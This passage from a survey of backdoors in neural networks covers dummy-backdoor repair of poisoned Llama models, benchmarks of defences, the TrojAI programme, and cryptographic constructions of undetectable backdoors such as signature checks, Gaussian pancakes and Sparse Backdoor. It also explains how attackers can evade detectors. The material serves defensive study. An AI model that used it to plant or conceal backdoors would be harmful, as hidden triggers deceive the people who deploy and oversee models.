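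Peng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the repair method. This attacker trained two backdoored networks together with the curve between them, so that the backdoor would keep working along the curve, but the repair still removed it. Peng and colleagues did not test backdoors planted by editing weights. The method changes weights throughout the network, so it might disturb a dormant neuron that fine-tuning would leave alone, but this would need an experiment to confirm.

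### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair language models by planting a second backdoor. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to misbehave in response to a trigger the defender chose, then fine-tunes it again to behave properly when that trigger is present. If the attacker's backdoor relies on the same internal mechanism, the second round of fine-tuning should disable that backdoor too.

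To see whether backdoors share a mechanism, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger changes a model's internal state. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the state at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, the average change is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left(h_\ell(\mathcal{A}(x))-h_\ell(x)\right)$$

Researchers planted pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, then compared the directions of the changes on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind, such as two different strings of characters, scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Some pairs of different kinds, such as a string and a literary style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

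The defender needs the model's weights and needs to know what the attacker's backdoor is meant to do, but doesn't need to know its trigger. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. The table shows how often a poisoned 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Pruning | Dummy backdoor |
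|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% |
| Particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 2.0% |

The pruning in this comparison removed only about 0.15% of the model's parameters, so it was a mild version of the method. The repaired Llama model was about as helpful as before, while a Mistral model's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 out of 10 to 4.1. Each success rate comes from a single run with 99 requests, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

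The method fails if the defender guesses the wrong goal for the attacker. Removing a dummy backdoor that made a model insult users hardly weakened a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. This is a serious limitation for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because the backdoor could have any purpose. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors at once, though this may make the model less useful.

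All the backdoors in these experiments came from poisoned data, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about it could try to make their trigger change the model in an unusual direction. Weight editing might do this even if the attacker doesn't aim for it. Lazarus, for example, writes its command with a separate chain of neurons, and there is no obvious reason why unlearning a dummy backdoor would disable that chain.

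### The same defences on harder tasks

Developers usually choose the tests for their own defences, so Abad and colleagues tested 16 existing defences under the same conditions. They used five poisoning attacks, four architectures and three datasets, with up to 20% of the data poisoned. The more than 3,000 experiments took over 170 days of computing. The researchers did not test weight editing, and the five attacks were standard, not designed to evade the defences.

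On MNIST, two of the defences reduced attack success rates to between 10% and 18% while keeping clean accuracy above 90%. One of them, NAD, was also the best overall on CIFAR-100, though about 25% of attacks on convolutional networks still succeeded. But NAD badly damaged accuracy on the full ImageNet. Only Meta-Sift worked well there on all four architectures, with attack success rates of at most 1% and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%.

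Meta-Sift works on the training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has only the finished network, and it can't detect a backdoor that the attacker added by editing the weights. It also did badly on CIFAR-100, where it left networks with about 12% accuracy. None of the 16 defences was reliable on all three datasets.

The results also depended on the architecture and the attack. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% for one convolutional network but only to about 51% for a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. Several defences easily stopped patch attacks but not a clean-label attack called Narcissus. The defences that stopped Narcissus most completely reduced clean accuracy to below 10%, which makes the network useless. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors usually recognised models with patch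 backdoors but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

Some defences harmed clean networks. With no poison in the data, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 after a defence ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. A defender who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore sometimes greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that had no backdoor.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that careful tuning might have produced better results. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor can't tune a defence by watching the attack success rate fall. Chance also affected the results, since the attack success rate varied widely for more than half the defences they tested when they repeated one experiment ten times.

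Their review of 183 papers helps explain why published results look better. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The five most commonly used attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Many defences also need clean training data, which someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have.

In Abad and colleagues' count, researchers considered an adaptive attacker for 58% of defences, with a share of 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers. Researchers may consider an adaptive attacker without testing a strong one, so these figures don't show how many defences would survive.

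### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI was a larger test of inspection, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and aimed to detect backdoors in finished models, because many organisations use models from outsiders and can't see how they were trained. A second phase, from 2022, added methods for removing backdoors and covered more kinds of model. Research teams developed detectors, and separate test teams evaluated them on models the developers had not seen. NIST ran a public leaderboard so other researchers could take part.

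*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detection. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. This is a problem for defenders looking for an edit like Lazarus, which changes only a few neurons out of many thousands.

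The second approach, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger as Neural Cleanse does. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Detectors rarely transferred well from one kind of model to another, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

Neither approach solved the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible triggers, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ triggers of three tokens. A search for an image trigger can adjust each pixel gradually, but a search for a text trigger has to switch between whole tokens. The defender also has no short list of target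 classes to try, because the model can write anything. A trigger may even be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording.

The programme also found many "natural Trojans", which are weaknesses that a model develops by itself. For instance, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so these shortcuts are worth finding, but they make it harder to tell whether anyone tampered with the model. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. Repairs reduced the threat, but defenders couldn't be certain that no part of the backdoor was left.

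TrojAI's methods for placing triggers included training, weight manipulation and changes to the architecture. The programme's overall findings combine results from these methods, so they don't show how well detectors work against edited weights alone, or against an attacker who has adapted to a particular detector.

### What success against poisoned models leaves open

Results from poisoned models may not hold for edited ones, because a detector trained on poisoned models learns the traces that training leaves, and an edit may leave different traces. Edited weights can still be detected, as the detector built for Lazarus showed.

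The full-knowledge attacker has another advantage if they also know the detector. They can run it on an edited network in private, and deliver the network only if it passes. Suppose a detector misses 10% of backdoored networks, and the attacker makes 20 different versions of an edit. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

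In practice the mistakes may not be independent, because similar edits may leave similar traces. Even so, the attacker can keep trying different edits to the final network and checking the results, which someone who only contributes poisoned data cannot do.

A defender can make the detector harder to evade by keeping some of its random choices secret, for instance by training a new version of ARCGEN after the model arrives. The attacker could still train similar detectors and look for an edit that passes all of them. The adaptive attackers in Yang and colleagues' tests had the exact detector, so the results don't show how much secrecy would help.

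## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors can escape every detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. This is a stronger result than showing that a backdoor gets past today's detectors, because better ones may still catch it.

### Detection as a guessing game

The proofs define detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the defender has to guess which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the defender's advantage measures how much better they do than that:

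$$\text{Adv}=\left|2\Pr[\text{correct}]-1\right|$$

Suppose a detector flags 60% of backdoored models and 40% of clean ones. It is right 60% of the time, so its advantage is |2 × 0.6 − 1| = 0.2. The advantage always equals the difference between the two flag rates. A detector that flags every model therefore has an advantage of zero, even though it catches every backdoor.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm's advantage over guessing, when telling backdoored models from clean ones, shrinks towards zero as the model grows. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Trying every possible secret key is not efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys. The proofs assume that some well-studied problem has no efficient solution, and show that anyone with an efficient detector could use it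 to solve that problem.

The result also depends on whether the defender is black-box, with queries only, or white-box, with the complete model.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes how to hide a backdoor in any model from a black-box defender. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a check to the model that tests whether some of the least significant digits in an application are a valid digital signature of another part of it. If they are, the model reverses its decision. The company keeps the private key, so it can sell approvals by telling customers how to change small details, such as the last digits of the amount they request.

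The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that the clean and backdoored models treat differently. Signature schemes are designed to make forgery infeasible, and the proof assumes that they do. Even if the bank has seen several doctored applications, it can't make a new one.

This attacker doesn't need the training data or the inference set. A full-knowledge attacker can check that a trigger never occurs in the inference set, but a valid signature is so unlikely to occur by chance that no check is necessary. The backdoor can also be built to survive further training by gradient descent. But the guarantee of undetectability doesn't cover a defender who reads the weights and might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures.

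### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The same paper presents a backdoor that stays hidden from a white-box defender, even one who also has the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that turns an input $x$ into a long list of random features and trains a simple classifier on them:

$$\Phi(x)=\cos\left(2\pi(Gx+b)\right),\qquad h(x)=\text{sign}\left(w\cdot\Phi(x)\right)$$

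Training sets only the weights $w$. The matrix $G$ contains Gaussian random numbers and $b$ contains random offsets. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but cheats only when drawing the random numbers for $G$.

The attacker picks a secret vector $q$ and draws each row $g$ of $G$ so that $g\cdot q$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $q$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if $g\cdot x+b$ is 0.1, the feature is cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. If $g\cdot q$ is 3.5, adding $q$ changes the feature to cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. When all the features change sign, so does their weighted sum, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

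The rows of $G$ fall into evenly spaced bands along the direction of $q$, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. The rows look like ordinary Gaussian noise in every other direction, so a defender who doesn't know the direction has to find it. The proof assumes that finding it is infeasible, which is known as the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient way to find it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently.

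A similar construction works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random weights. It relies on the hardness of a different problem, Sparse PCA.

These results also limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An attacker who could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method could make a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from those classifiers, but that has an adversarial example for every input.

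*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026) describes a working version of the first construction, written with two standard Python libraries. The classifier took 64 numbers as input and used 1,200 random features, and the secret vector changed ten of the 64 numbers. The backdoored model's accuracy on unmodified inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the secret vector changed 86.9% of the answers, while adding a random vector changed 48.9%. After the researchers tightened the pattern in $G$, the secret vector changed at least 99.8% of the answers.

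A fake vector already changed about half the answers, which suggests that the trigger was not a subtle change for so small a classifier.

The researchers could not distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with any of six statistical tests, three on the random features and three on the models' outputs. They also found no difference when they ran the tests on two clean models. This suggests that the tests don't raise false alarms, but it doesn't establish that they could detect a real backdoor.

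The researchers used at most 128 input numbers and don't claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. They also didn't test a detector designed for this attack. They point out that the attacker adds the same vector every time, so someone who logs inputs might notice the repeated change.

### Sparse Backdoor

Clean weights in a random-feature model should look like Gaussian noise, but no such standard is known for a trained image classifier. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues presented Sparse Backdoor, an attack that addresses this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights.

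The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. In these layers, each column of weights leads to one neuron. The attacker replaces a column $w_j$ with

$$\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s$$

Here $\eta_j$ is the masking noise, with variance $\tau^2$ in each entry. The secret vector $s$ has length 1 and only a few non-zero entries, and is the same for all the altered columns in a layer. The random number $\xi_j$, with variance $\sigma^2$, determines how strongly neuron $j$ responds to a signal along $s$.

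Before changing any weights, the attacker searches for a faint trigger that changes each colour value by at most 24 out of 255 and shifts the network's internal representation of a picture mainly in a few randomly chosen entries. The average shift in those entries gives the direction $s$. Ordinary pictures should have little signal along $s$, so the extra term barely affects them. In the last layer, the attacker assigns the largest $\xi_j$ to the target class. If the network has several fully connected layers, each one passes the signal on along a new secret direction.

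In the detection game, the clean model gets the noise $\eta_j$ but not the backdoor term $\xi_j s$. A defender who knows the original weights can subtract them and divide by $\tau$. The altered columns then come from one of two distributions:

$$\mathcal{N}(0,I)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathcal{N}(0,\,I+\theta ss^{T}),\qquad \theta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The second distribution has extra variation along $s$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and Sparse PCA is the case where the direction has few non-zero entries. If the signal is weak and there are few columns, noise hides the extra variation from anyone who doesn't know $s$. If a column has 512 weights and $s$ has 22 non-zero entries, there are about $2\times10^{38}$ possible sets of positions for those entries.

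Let $d$ be the length of a column, $k$ the number of non-zero entries in $s$, and $t$ the number of altered columns. Researchers believe that detection is infeasible if $\theta$ grows more slowly than

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

and $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$. They have linked this belief to the planted clique problem, which is to detect a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network.

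The proof turns a backdoor detector into a method for solving Sparse PCA, which here means identifying which of two distributions some data came from. Someone could scale the data, add them to a network's weights and run the detector on the result. If the detector could recognise the backdoor, it would also reveal which distribution the data came from.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three datasets, with ten runs for each of the nine configurations. The table shows the averages.

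| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
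| House numbers (SVHN) | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| German traffic signs | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but less often on most of the other configurations. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, a wider range than the 1.5 to 8 points given in the abstract. A user who knows what accuracy to expect would probably notice a loss of nine points, whatever the weights look like. Some of the success came from the trigger alone, which made the small network classify 28.6% of house-number images as the target class before any edit to its weights.

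Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had a mean advantage of 0.12 at telling the backdoored networks from the noisy clean ones. Each detector was tested on only ten networks of each kind per configuration, so even a detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would have an average measured advantage of about 0.16. The highest advantage was 0.5, which a detector called UNICORN achieved in two configurations.

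Fine-tuning did not reliably stop the attack. It reduced its success rate on house numbers from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18, but left it above 99% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks.

### How far the Sparse Backdoor proof reaches

The clean model in the game is the original network plus noise, so a defender who has the original weights could compare hashes and reject both the clean and the backdoored model. The proof concerns only whether the defender can tell harmless noise from noise that hides a backdoor. This matters most when the attacker is the publisher and nobody else has the original.

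But an honest publisher has no obvious reason to add Gaussian noise to a finished model. The proof doesn't rule out a detector that rejects every model with such noise. This detector would have no advantage in this game, but it might cause few false alarms in practice. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their test results also apply to the original network, because it classifies almost every picture the same way as the noisy one. That follows for a detector that uses only the predicted classes, but not for one that examines the weights.

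The settings in the experiments were also far from the range in which Sparse PCA is thought to be hard. For ResNet-18 on the ten-class datasets, $k$ is 22, $d$ is 512 and $t$ is 10, so the expression for the hard range comes to about 17. The experiments used a $\theta$ of at least $419k$, or about 9,200. The theorem's condition concerns how fast $\theta$ grows as networks get larger, so a single large value doesn't contradict it, but the theorem offers little assurance about these particular networks.

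With these settings, the backdoor term in a typical column is about 96$\tau$ long, while the noise is about 23$\tau$ long. A defender who subtracted the original weights would see ten changes almost along the same line. Pure noise would give ten changes almost at right angles to each other, so this defender should win the game easily. This is a calculation from the published settings, not an experimental result. It doesn't apply to a defender without the original weights, because the trained weights may hide the pattern.

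The proof also requires the noisy model to be free of backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it is because it classifies "every input" as the original does, but their theorem covers only inputs with a large enough margin, meaning the gap between the two highest class scores. If the highest score is 12 and the next is 2, noise that changes each score by less than 5 can't change the answer, but if the scores are 6.1 and 6.0, even a tiny amount of noise can change it.

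They assume that nearly all ordinary inputs have a sufficient margin. In the tests, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures. A backdoor may affect far fewer inputs than the nearly 3% on which the networks disagreed in the worst case, so agreement on most ordinary pictures can't by itself rule one out. The margin condition also doesn't cover pictures with an arbitrary trigger added. Still, random noise is unlikely to create a working backdoor, and the triggers the researchers tried worked about equally often on the noisy and original networks.

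Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is asymptotic. The detector's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but the guarantee gives no limit on that advantage at any particular width. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than the guarantee for signature-based backdoors.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) instead used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. According to Choudhary and colleagues, this method can hide backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and language models, but it is still impractical.

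### Adding noise to the input

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. One method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and combines the answers. The noise may destroy a trigger that is a small, easily disrupted change to the input.

The toy neuron that detects a white patch shows why this can fail. It switches on when the brightness of nine pixels adds up to more than 8.5. Noise that darkens each white pixel by 0.1 on average reduces the sum to about 8.1 and switches the neuron off. An attacker who expects the noise can set the threshold at 7 instead. On MNIST the corner is always dark, so ordinary pictures still won't activate the backdoor.

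*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* therefore limits its guarantee for smoothing to cases where the defender knows how much the trigger can change the input. An attacker who knows the type and amount of noise can design a trigger that survives it. Stronger noise might work, but it could also ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

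Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing is weak because it relies on the model's answers near the suspect input, and an attacker can corrupt all of them. They instead query the model on inputs spread over the whole range and calculate the answer from its responses.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, and an attacker has corrupted the model at an input $x^*$ and all nearby inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$. If the model outputs 3 at a distance of 1 from $x^*$ and 5 at a distance of 2 in the same direction, a straight line through these values gives 1 at $x^*$, without using the model's output there. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the input range, so a model that is accurate on average is probably accurate at both. The defender repeats this with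 other pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates.

The result is guaranteed to be close to a standard answer that doesn't depend on the attacker's choices. The standard answer is accurate on average but may be wrong for a particular input. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or know anything about the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for three kinds of problem. In each, the inputs must be uniformly distributed over either all strings of $n$ bits or a bounded convex region of $n$-dimensional space. Both the suspect model and the simple function that approximates the true labels must meet the accuracy condition in the table.

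| The true labels are close to | Required accuracy | What the defender obtains |
|---|---|---|
| A function of $n$ bits whose Fourier coefficients are all either 0 or at least $\tau$ in size | Mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$ | A complete new model |
| A linear function of $n$ numbers | Within $\delta/20n$ on all but a small fraction of inputs | An answer within $\delta$ of the standard one |
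| A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ numbers | Within $\delta/O(nd^2)^d$ on all but a fraction below $1/20d$ of inputs | An answer within $\delta$ of the standard one |

In the first row, $\tau$ is a threshold unrelated to the noise in Sparse Backdoor. A Fourier coefficient measures how closely a function follows the parity of a particular set of bits. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which sets matter, then estimates their coefficients from trusted labelled examples. The basic methods in the other two rows need no labelled examples.

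The suspect model must be very accurate. For a linear function of 100 numbers, its output must usually be within 0.0005 of the true value to guarantee an answer within 1 of the standard one. The first method also covers classifiers that behave like decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. With 128 input bits and trees up to seven questions deep, the model can be wrong on at most one in about 590,000 inputs.

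The defender can check the model's accuracy with trusted random examples, but usually has to assume that the true labels have the structure the theorems require. Photographs aren't uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that their labels are close to one of these functions. The theorems therefore don't give a way to repair the image classifiers in the Sparse Backdoor experiments.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a limit on removing backdoors. A defender with trusted examples could always ignore the suspect model and train a new one, so removal is useful only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. If the labels have no structure, querying the suspect model is essentially no better than collecting more random examples. The same is true for methods that must work with every possible distribution of inputs.

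### Recognising a triggered input

A defender who can recognise a triggered input when it arrives may not need to judge the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of detection as a different game, for classifiers with two possible answers.

The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a clean classifier $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$. The referee then draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $\mathcal{D}$. In this game, the trigger is a single complete input, not a patch. After seeing it, the attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the same class, with

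$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\right]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either the clean classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, and has to say which. They have white-box access and can draw more random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.

The positive results here require the trigger to be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose both the trigger and the clean classifier could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same. The full-knowledge attacker normally picks the trigger, so these results don't automatically apply to that attacker.

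If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best probability of being right is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\left(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$, is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's success rate approaches 100% if and only if $\varepsilon$ becomes much smaller than $1/\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

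The defender does this by relearning the classifier from small samples of the classifier's answers. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 random inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one whose answer the backdoor changed. The defender uses each of many such samples to predict the answer for the suspect input, and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the classifier's actual answer. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, this fails at most about 1.5% of the time. Large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer inputs.

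The general method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

Sometimes the defender can do better by looking at how the model reaches its answer. For example, if the model is a decision tree with up to 1,000 endpoints and its inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the defender can reject any input that needs 20 or more questions to reach an endpoint. Each such endpoint receives at most one in $2^{20}$ inputs (about one in a million), so the defender rejects at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

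The rule also catches triggers if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in $2^{40}$. Suppose the trigger needs $a$ questions in the clean tree and $b$ in the backdoored one. All inputs with the same answers to those questions also get different results from the two trees, and they make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. So $a+b$ must be more than 40. A random trigger almost always needs fewer than 20 questions in the clean tree, so it needs more than 20 in the backdoored one.

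If secure obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient defence works for every polynomial-size Boolean circuit. A defender who has the entire circuit and the trigger may still do no better than guessing. The result is about the whole class of circuits, so it doesn't prove that ordinary trained networks can't be defended.

The attacker in that proof builds the clean circuit from a secret key and gives the defender only scrambled versions. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the original key could easily recognise the trigger. Information about how someone built a model may therefore reveal a backdoor even when the finished model doesn't.
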